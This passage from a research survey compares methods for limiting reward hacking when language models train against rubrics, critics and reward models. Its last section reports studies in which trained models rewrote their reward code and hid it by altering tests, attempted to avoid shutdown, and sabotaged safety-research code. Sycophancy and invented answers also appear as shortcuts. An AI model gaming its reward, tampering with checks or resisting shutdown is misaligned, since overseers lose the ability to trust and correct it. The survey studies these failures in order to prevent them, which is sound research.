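| EvoRubric | Extra criteria for a rubric | Passing a validity check, separating answers and agreeing with other sets of criteria | A frozen copy of the original policy, and a fixed starting rubric |

RLAC, from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, treats a response as correct only if it meets every criterion:

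quality = lowest value of R(x, y, c) over all criteria c

R is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. If each claim in a biography is scored this way, 29 true claims and one false one average 0.97, but the lowest score is 0. Checking every claim takes a lot of work, and checking one at random would find the false claim only one time in 30. RLAC trains a critic to pick the claim most likely to be false. An outside program, the *validator*, then checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

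Unlike the critic in debate, this critic can't earn reward through rhetoric, because the validator rewards it only for finding real errors. On eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter policy, training raised the share of correct claims from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every claim during training raised it to 86.7% but needed 5.7 times as many checks, while using a fixed reward model raised it to only 72.3%. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones for a smaller policy, that policy's accuracy fell slightly below its starting level. The method therefore depends on the validator, which can't use an encyclopedia to check whether advice is wise or a story is moving.

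EvoRubrics, from Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, trains a rubric writer and a policy as two small sets of added weights on one shared base model. At each step, the policy writes several answers and the rubric writer produces several rubrics. A frozen judge scores every answer against every rubric, and the policy's reward for an answer is its average score. The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts:

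- **Separation.** How much the answers' scores differ under the rubric.
- **Variety.** How different the criteria are from one another.
- **Alignment.** How closely the rubric resembles an existing reference rubric.
- **Usefulness.** How much the answers' scores on the reference rubric rise when the policy revises them using the new rubric.

A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions against an opponent that writes rubrics scored 36.6% on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 27.8% when trained on the reference rubrics alone. Part of this gain did not require training the opponent, because a rubric writer that was kept fixed also led to a higher score than the reference rubrics did.

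*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single policy to write both the answers and the criteria for grading them. For each prompt, the policy writes eight answers, then four sets of new criteria based on the differences between the answers. A frozen copy of the original policy rejects invalid or redundant criteria, and a separate frozen model grades the answers. The reward for each answer combines its scores on a fixed starting rubric and on the new criteria.

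Each configuration was trained three times, and a judge from a different developer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, evaluated the results. An 8-billion-parameter policy that learned to write new criteria as it trained averaged 56.3 across five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science. It averaged 52.9 with fixed rubrics and 53.2 when a separate, untrained model of the same size wrote the new criteria. When the updates no longer rewarded the policy for writing good criteria, its HealthBench score fell from 45.1 to 41.6, so learning to write them seems to have contributed to its performance.

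These two systems reward their rubric writers for separating the answers, not directly for low scores. This discourages impossible demands. But like DR Tulu's rule for keeping criteria, the reward gives little weight to a fault that all the answers share.

### Looking for flaws before training begins

An opponent can also attack the judge before the policy starts to train. The objective then stays fixed during policy training, which avoids the instability of training both at once. But the opponent can't respond if the policy later finds a new shortcut.

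In Adv-RM, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train an attacking policy to find responses on which two reward models disagree. Its reward is

R₁ − λR₂, as long as R₁ is above the original policy's average score

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is usually greater than 1. The attacker therefore looks for responses that the first model scores high and the second scores low. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

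Bukharin and colleagues then paired about 1,000 such responses with better-than-average ones from the original policy, labeled the attacks as worse, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Policies could train on the new reward models for about three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

The search misses errors that both reward models make. With λ = 2, a response that scores 2 with the first model and −1 with the second gives the attacker a reward of 4. A flattering response that both models overrate with a score of 2 gives it −2, so the attacker learns to avoid such responses. Disagreement between the models is also a poor measure of quality in ordinary responses. In a test that used a stronger reward model to judge quality, the correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 for the original policy's responses, compared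 with −0.70 for the attacker's.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing*, the work by Beigi and colleagues mentioned earlier, resembles the proposal for a deliberate cheat and supplies its missing good examples from existing preference data. A *Hacker* trains to get high scores from a frozen reward model, while an *Auditor* reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to tell the Hacker's responses from ones that people preferred. Since some high-scoring Hacker responses may be good, the method keeps those that outscore the preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unusual way. After this contest, the Auditor is frozen and adjusts the reward for training the real policy:

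adjusted reward = R × A^γ

A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets how strict the adjustment is. With γ = 1, a score of 3 becomes 2.7 if A is 0.9 and 0.6 if A is 0.2. The formula works only with positive scores, because an A of 0.2 would raise a suspicious response's score from −2 to −0.4. Developers may have to shift the reward model's scores first.

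Beigi and colleagues compared the two methods on sycophancy, measured by how often an 8-billion-parameter policy gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 |
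| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. Using the Hacker's responses to retrain the reward model was less effective, perhaps because that model then had to learn both what people like and what counts as cheating. However, the researchers tested only known problems (sycophancy, excessive length and cheating in code) and checked the good examples against measurements specific to each task. An unknown fault that is common in preferred responses would appear among the Auditor's good examples.

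*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding and fixing flaws in the rubric itself. It prompts a language model to write a response that meets every criterion but is still bad. For a question about the capital of France, one such response correctly names Paris but says it is in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric, and the method accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses points. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

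The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best alternative method. The number of criteria hardly grew. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that corrected for length or style. These searches cover only the attacks that a language model generates, so they may miss shortcuts that a policy discovers during training.

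### Objections to harmless things

An opponent that must always find something wrong may object to good work. In the debate experiments, some instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding lowered its reward. Some of its late critiques quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's votes, but seldom a majority.

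Written criteria can do more damage, because a bad criterion changes the reward for every answer to the prompt. Three annotators examined the extra criteria that EvoRubric had kept for 20 medical prompts. They found that 8 of 157 criteria (5%) were invalid with the validity check, compared with 75 of 192 (39%) without it. Those 75 included 30 that conflicted with the facts and others that demanded an arbitrary style or length. Removing the check lowered the policy's score on the medical benchmark LLMEval-Med from 53.8 to 47.8, below the 49.3 it had scored before training. Its HealthBench score fell by only 2 points, so a developer who tracked HealthBench alone might have missed most of the harm.

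RubricArmor's results support the same conclusion. In one variant, the attacker described possible faults without writing a response that contained them, so nobody could confirm that the faults were real. Rubrics repaired using these descriptions were 69.1% accurate on a set of difficult chat responses, down from 74.7% for the original rubrics. Repairs based on confirmed faults raised accuracy to 78.7%.

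RLAC's validator dismisses false accusations, but a critic that keeps making them still wastes its checks. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, about 81% of the claims it flagged eventually turned out to be true, compared with about 60% for a critic that kept training. The policy trained against the frozen critic also wrote more cautiously:

| Critic (4-billion-parameter policy) | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share true |
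|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

With the frozen critic, a slightly higher share of the policy's claims were true, but this was partly because the policy said less. With the trained critic, the policy made more true claims than before training and still removed most of the false ones. Readers who care most about avoiding errors might prefer the shorter biographies, so the table does not show that either critic is better for every purpose.

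Other evidence on whether the critic needs training is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found no benefit from untrained critics, but they also cite a best-of-n sampling experiment in which adding a critic improved accuracy and optimising the critic added little.

### When both sides drift together

In debate, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the solver and critic can't both gain from the same change. This discourages them from cooperating to fool the judge, though Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models might collude anyway.

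A policy and a rubric writer have no such conflict, and both can gain from a criterion that has little to do with quality. Ding and colleagues tested a version of EvoRubrics without a reference rubric. This version drops the alignment reward and measures usefulness by how much an answer's score improves on the writer's own rubric. Suppose two of four answers include a section headed "Summary", and one of the four recommends a dangerous dose. Scores on a criterion requiring the heading have a standard deviation of 0.5, and adding the heading where it is missing raises the average score by 0.5. Scores on a criterion about the dose have a standard deviation of 0.43, and fixing the error raises the average by only 0.25. The writer would earn more for the heading criterion, which the policy could easily meet. If usefulness were measured on a reference rubric that covered the dose but not the heading,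 the dose criterion would be more useful.

The results fit this concern but do not prove it. All the reinforcement learning runs below started from the fine-tuned policy:

| 4-billion-parameter policy | HealthBench (hard) | Another medical benchmark | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
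| Trained rubric writer, no reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Trained rubric writer, with reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |

Without the reference, the policy improved on the kind of question it trained on and got slightly worse on the other two tests. But scores fell by similar amounts with fixed rubrics, which cannot drift, so the cause may be training on only one kind of question. The reference clearly made a difference when the rubric writer was also being trained, although each result comes from one run and the same model was the judge in both training and evaluation.

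Ding and colleagues see another sign of drift in how accurately the self-trained writer's rubrics picked the better of two responses. Accuracy improved most over the original model on safety questions, from 28.8% to 53.8%, and they attribute this emphasis on safety to the medical training data. However, the fine-tuned model had already reached 57.5% on these questions before the two sides began training together, so the emphasis probably came from the fine-tuning.

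EvoRubric has more protection because its validity check, grader and starting rubric never change. It also rewards a set of criteria for agreeing with the other sets on how to rank the answers, but Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this agreement doesn't show the ranking is correct. The same policy writes all four sets, so they can all miss the same problems, as an ensemble of similar judges can. The validity check also comes from that policy, and because it is frozen, it may accept the same mistaken criteria throughout training.

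As a check from outside this loop, human raters compared EvoRubric's answers to 50 medical prompts with those of a policy trained with GPT-4.1 as the criterion writer. Overall, they preferred EvoRubric's answers in 48% of cases and the other policy's in 38%. EvoRubric's answers won most clearly on conciseness and relevance. They won 42% of comparisons on factual correctness and lost 44%, and they also lost more often than they won on completeness.

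## Changing the objective in planned stages

Planned stages avoid the danger that a policy and its opponent will drift together, because developers decide before training what will change and by what rule. The word *curriculum* covers two kinds of plan. In a *curriculum of objectives*, the criteria or their weights change from stage to stage, so the same story can earn different rewards at steps 50 and 500. In a *curriculum of tasks*, the prompts get harder while the reward function stays the same. For example, a fiction policy might progress from single scenes to whole stories under one rubric.

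A curriculum of tasks can affect reward hacking even when the reward function is fixed, because a prompt's difficulty determines how often honest work scores as well as a shortcut.

### Harder tasks under the same reward

Suppose a policy writes eight responses to a hard prompt. Seven are honest attempts that score 0, and one uses a shortcut that scores 1. The mean is 0.125, so the shortcut has an advantage of 0.875 and is the only response that training reinforces. On an easier prompt, four of the honest attempts might also score 1, which raises the mean to 0.625:

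| Responses | Advantage, hard prompt | Advantage, easier prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The shortcut | +0.875 | +0.375 |
| Four honest attempts | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| Three other honest attempts | −0.125 | −0.625 |

On the easier prompt, the shortcut gets less than half the advantage it had on the hard one, and four honest responses get the same advantage as the shortcut. The contrast is greater if the algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the shortcut's advantage 2.65 on the hard prompt and 0.77 on the easier one. This fits the maths experiments of Lyu and colleagues, where all the exploitation occurred on hard problems.

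On easier prompts, the shortcut still does better on average than honest work. The seven honest attempts average slightly below zero (−0.05), because three of them fail and the shortcut never does. But training can now reinforce the honest attempts that succeed, and as more of them do, the shortcut's advantage shrinks towards zero. The argument for starting with easy tasks is that the policy learns to do the work while honest attempts are being rewarded, and can then sometimes succeed honestly on harder prompts.

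To follow such a plan, developers need to know how hard each prompt is for the policy, and the judge's scores can mislead them. If the policy cannot answer a prompt honestly but uses a shortcut in half its responses, the prompt's measured success rate is 50% and it looks ideally difficult. A schedule that picks prompts by success rate would keep choosing it.

There is little direct evidence that task curricula reduce hacking, and the closest study concerns questions about images. For *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), ten experts reviewed 500 answers from each of four benchmarks, looking for correct answers with faulty reasoning or shortcuts. These were 2.5% to 4.7% less common, depending on the benchmark, with the paper's curriculum-trained model than with two other reasoning models. Those models lacked the curriculum but also differed in other ways, so the staging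 may not explain the result.

### Tasks with no honest solution

An impossible task is the extreme case of a hard prompt. If a user asks for a summary of a missing attachment, no honest response can meet criteria about the attachment's contents, but an invented summary might. More attempts do not help, because the only successful responses that training can reinforce are invented ones.

Developers can remove such prompts, or add a criterion that rewards pointing out the missing file, but they must first find them. One untested proposal would let the policy appeal against a task. It would attach evidence that is easy to check and state the probability p that the appeal will succeed. A cheap judge would decide the obvious cases and pass difficult ones to stronger judges and finally to people. The reward for the appeal would be

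−(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If an appeal has a 30% chance of success, a policy that states 0.3 earns −0.21 on average, and one that states 0.9 earns −0.57, so exaggeration does not pay. Saying nothing would earn 0, however, which is better than either. Developers would therefore also have to penalise missed appeals, for example by planting tasks that they know to be impossible. The policy might then learn to recognise the planted tasks and appeal only against those.

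### Adding criteria one at a time

One argument for staging the objective is that equal weights make the effect of any single criterion hard to detect. With 13 equally weighted criteria, meeting one more raises the reward by only 0.08, and differences on the other 12 can easily hide that change. Giving one criterion much more weight makes its effect clearer, and later moving on to another limits how long the policy optimises any one of them.

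Few studies of staged objectives for open-ended text have tracked quality during training with a judge that did not supply the reward. The main one is *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story addresses the prompt, and adds another every 100 steps, beginning with plot and character and ending with originality at step 1,200.

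The judge is a frozen copy of the original policy. For each criterion, it compares every pair among eight stories, and a story's score is the share of the other seven that it beats. The newest criterion counts for half the reward:

reward = ½ × score on the newest criterion + ½ × average score on the earlier ones

The weight of each earlier criterion falls from 12.5% in the fifth stage, when there are four, to 4.2% in the thirteenth, when there are 12.

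Since one story's win is another's loss, the average reward in a group is always 0.5. The training score therefore cannot rise, and only an outside measurement can show whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge.

Motwani and colleagues chose the 100-step interval after training separate policies for 200 steps, each on a single criterion. Each policy kept improving on its own criterion, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

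They also give a formula for when training on comparisons improves quality:

gap = average difference in quality between two responses × judge's skill

If a judge is equally reliable on every pair of responses, its skill is its chance of picking the better one, minus ½. In a small, idealised training step, quality changes in proportion to this skill times the average difference in quality between the two responses. Suppose that difference is 0.2. If the judge picks the better response 70% of the time, the product is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04, so quality rises. If the policy finds a shortcut that lowers the judge's success rate to 40%, the product becomes −0.02 and further training makes the responses worse.

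With several criteria, the total gap is the weighted sum of the gaps for each criterion. If the policy has exploited the plot criterion (−0.02) but the new character criterion is still reliable (+0.04), equal weights give a total of +0.01, and quality starts to rise again. If the same shortcut also inflates the character score, the new criterion does not help. Staging therefore depends on successive judges not sharing an error, but here the same small model judges every stage.

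### What staging contributed

GPT-5.2 compared each trained policy's stories with the original policy's on a benchmark called FictionBench. Averaged over five runs, the staged policy's win rate rose to about 75% by step 1,300, while the win rate of a policy trained on a fixed rubric levelled off between 55% and 65%. On a measure of repetition where lower is better, the original policy scored 11.5, the fixed-rubric policy 13.6 and the staged policy 7.5.

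However, the staged policy learned from comparisons between stories and the fixed-rubric policy from ordinary scores. Further runs separate the two changes:

| Reward | FictionBench win rate | Creative Writing v3 win rate | LechMazur writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores, fixed rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Ordinary scores, staged | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Comparisons, fixed rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
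| Comparisons, staged | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the comparisons. Staging made almost no difference with ordinary scores, and with comparisons it helped on two benchmarks and hurt on the third. Each FictionBench evaluation uses only 40 pairs of stories, so a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

There is better evidence that staging kept the policy's writing varied. Without staging, the policy trained on comparisons lost 17% of its entropy within 300 steps. Entropy measures how unpredictable the policy's word choices are. With staging, the loss was 7% over the whole run. This variety matters because a policy that keeps producing alternatives is easier to steer away from a shortcut later.

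The order of the stages seems to matter little. Three random orders gave FictionBench win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, all at least as high as the planned order's, although two of them did worse on Creative Writing v3 (51.4% and 62.1%). If staging helps, it is probably because the emphasis shifts rather than because training moves from basic to advanced skills.

Three annotators preferred the staged policy's stories to the original policy's in 70.5% of comparisons. They did not compare the staged policy with one trained on the same rewards without stages, so their judgments do not show whether the staging itself improved the stories.

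Staging did more for health advice. With ordinary scores, it improved the HealthBench result by 13.4%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. On the subset of criteria that several physicians had validated, the improvements were 23.9% with staging and 7.5% with the fixed rubric. Adding comparisons raised the staged improvements only slightly, to 14.6% and 25.4%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so ordinary scores already provide most of the information. They drew some of their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's rubrics, so the benchmark is not a fully independent check. Final scores also cannot show whether exploitation had begun.

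It is also unclear whether the protection would last. The plan adds its last criterion at step 1,200 and never removes any, so the objective stops changing at that point. The fiction runs ended 100 steps later, before the policy had much time to exploit the final objective.

### Weights that follow the policy's mistakes

A plan can also specify a rule for changing the objective instead of a fixed order. In the method of Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, each stage uses a fixed rubric. At the end of the stage, a separate grading pass measures how often the policy fails each group of criteria, and the method multiplies the group's weight by

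exp(η × (group's failure rate − average failure rate))

With η at 0.5, a group that the policy fails 60% of the time gains about 10% in weight if the average failure rate is 40%. Limits prevent a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model may also reword an unclear criterion, but the method accepts the new wording only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a reference panel.

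A 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way scored 13.0 for accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with about 9.9 when the weights and wording stayed fixed. A policy retrained from the start on the final rubric scored only 9.0, barely above the original policy's 8.8. The final rubric was evidently not much better as a fixed target, so the sequence of changes may have mattered, but each result comes from one run.

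Results on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, suggest a smaller benefit. The staged method reached 78.4%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary GRPO, but Dr. GRPO, a variant of that training algorithm, reached 76.6% by itself.

Fan and Yoon tracked exploitation during training only for fixed rubrics. In a related test, they had another model delete everything in a response that met a criterion, and GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for that criterion 82% of the time. Besides staging, their method defends against exploitation by separately checking that the required content is present and supported. Removing those checks lowered the HealthBench score by 1.2 points.

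### Weights that follow the learning signal

POW3R, from Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, moves weight towards the criteria that currently separate a policy's responses. Before training, Tyagi and colleagues found, about half the criteria had no effect on the update because all the responses met them or none did. After each pass through the data, the method updates every criterion's weight:

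1. It calculates the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts on the criterion.
2. It divides this by the average for the criterion's category to get a ratio ρ.
3. It sets a target multiplier of ½ + ½ρ, with a minimum of 0.67 and a maximum of 1.5.
4. It moves the current multiplier a fifth of the way to the target.

Every category keeps the same total weight, so only the balance within it changes. For three equally weighted criteria in one category, and 16 responses:

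| Responses that meet the criterion | Standard deviation | Target multiplier | Eventual share of the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.67 | 21% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 31% |

In Tyagi and colleagues' own tests, POW3R did better than fixed weights. On difficult HealthBench questions, averaged over three runs, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 32.7 with POW3R and 29.6 with an ordinary weighted rubric. It scored 30.5 with a fixed reward that gave every category equal weight, so part of the gain came from the balancing. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, the three scores were 31.5, 29.9 and 30.7. On questions about images, POW3R reached the same scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. But the test judge came from the same developer as the training judge and used the same kind of rubric, so these results show faster progress on rubrics and provide little evidence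 about exploitation.

Yang and colleagues provided an outside test of POW3R when they compared it with Rubric Dropout. POW3R's late score was 27.0, against 28.2 for the fixed rubric. The two policies had peaked at almost the same level (31.0 and 31.2), but the POW3R policy was behind at every checkpoint they compared. The training judge also gave it more false credit, on 42.2% of criteria against 40.4% for the fixed rubric. Each method was run only once, so the difference of 1.2 in late scores could be due to chance.

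POW3R could plausibly strengthen the reward for a shortcut while the policy is adopting it. At that stage, some responses use the shortcut and others do not, so the criterion it satisfies separates them well and gets more weight. Suppose half the responses open with a bulleted summary that earns credit for "well-organized", while one response earns credit for a careful comparison of two treatments. In the table, the "well-organized" criterion would have 48% of the category's weight and the comparison criterion 31%.

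Once every response has the summary, the method reduces the weight of the summary criterion, but training then has no response without a summary to reinforce. The method also reduces the weight of a criterion that the policy has stopped meeting, which is when training on it would be most useful. Fan and Yoon's rule would raise that weight instead, although this has no effect until at least one response meets the criterion again.

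Both sets of results may be right. Tyagi and colleagues used a KL penalty and a learning rate less than a third of the one in the outside test. Their policies may have gained from faster learning without moving far enough to exploit the judge.

### Habits that outlast a stage

A policy carries its habits from one stage into the next, so an easily exploited early stage could do harm after it ends. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme version of this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that all rewarded some form of gaming, from flattering users' political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not had during training.

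The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have revealed this. A model without the curriculum never rewrote its reward in 100,000 attempts. The effect was small, but the model had gone from flattery to a very different kind of cheating. Retraining it to behave honestly on the early tasks made the tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

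Later experiments showed more carry-over. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on about a thousand examples of gaming the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple programs. The models then exploited scoring in new settings, and GPT-4.1 sometimes gave harmful advice or tried to avoid being shut down. However, these models learned by imitating written examples rather than by discovering the shortcuts through reward.

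In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about possible hacks and used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that allowed them. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, and it tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of cases. When the training instructions described hacking as acceptable, the model still hacked, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Whether cheating leads to other misbehaviour therefore depends partly on the context in which a model learns to cheat.

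None of these experiments introduced a rubric for advice or fiction in stages, so they don't show how often a stock phrase learned in one stage would lead to something worse in another. But they do give a reason to begin with the tasks and criteria that the judge assesses most reliably. Motwani and colleagues began with one criterion and a small judge, and trained the same policy through every stage. Adding criteria later reduced the weight of the first one but never removed it, so a shortcut learned in the first stage could keep earning some reward until the end.

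Restarting from the original policy worked best when Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward models, but it would discard the shortcut along with everything else the policy had learned in that stage. A less drastic option is to save the policy before each stage and return to that copy if a reference judge's scores show that quality has fallen.
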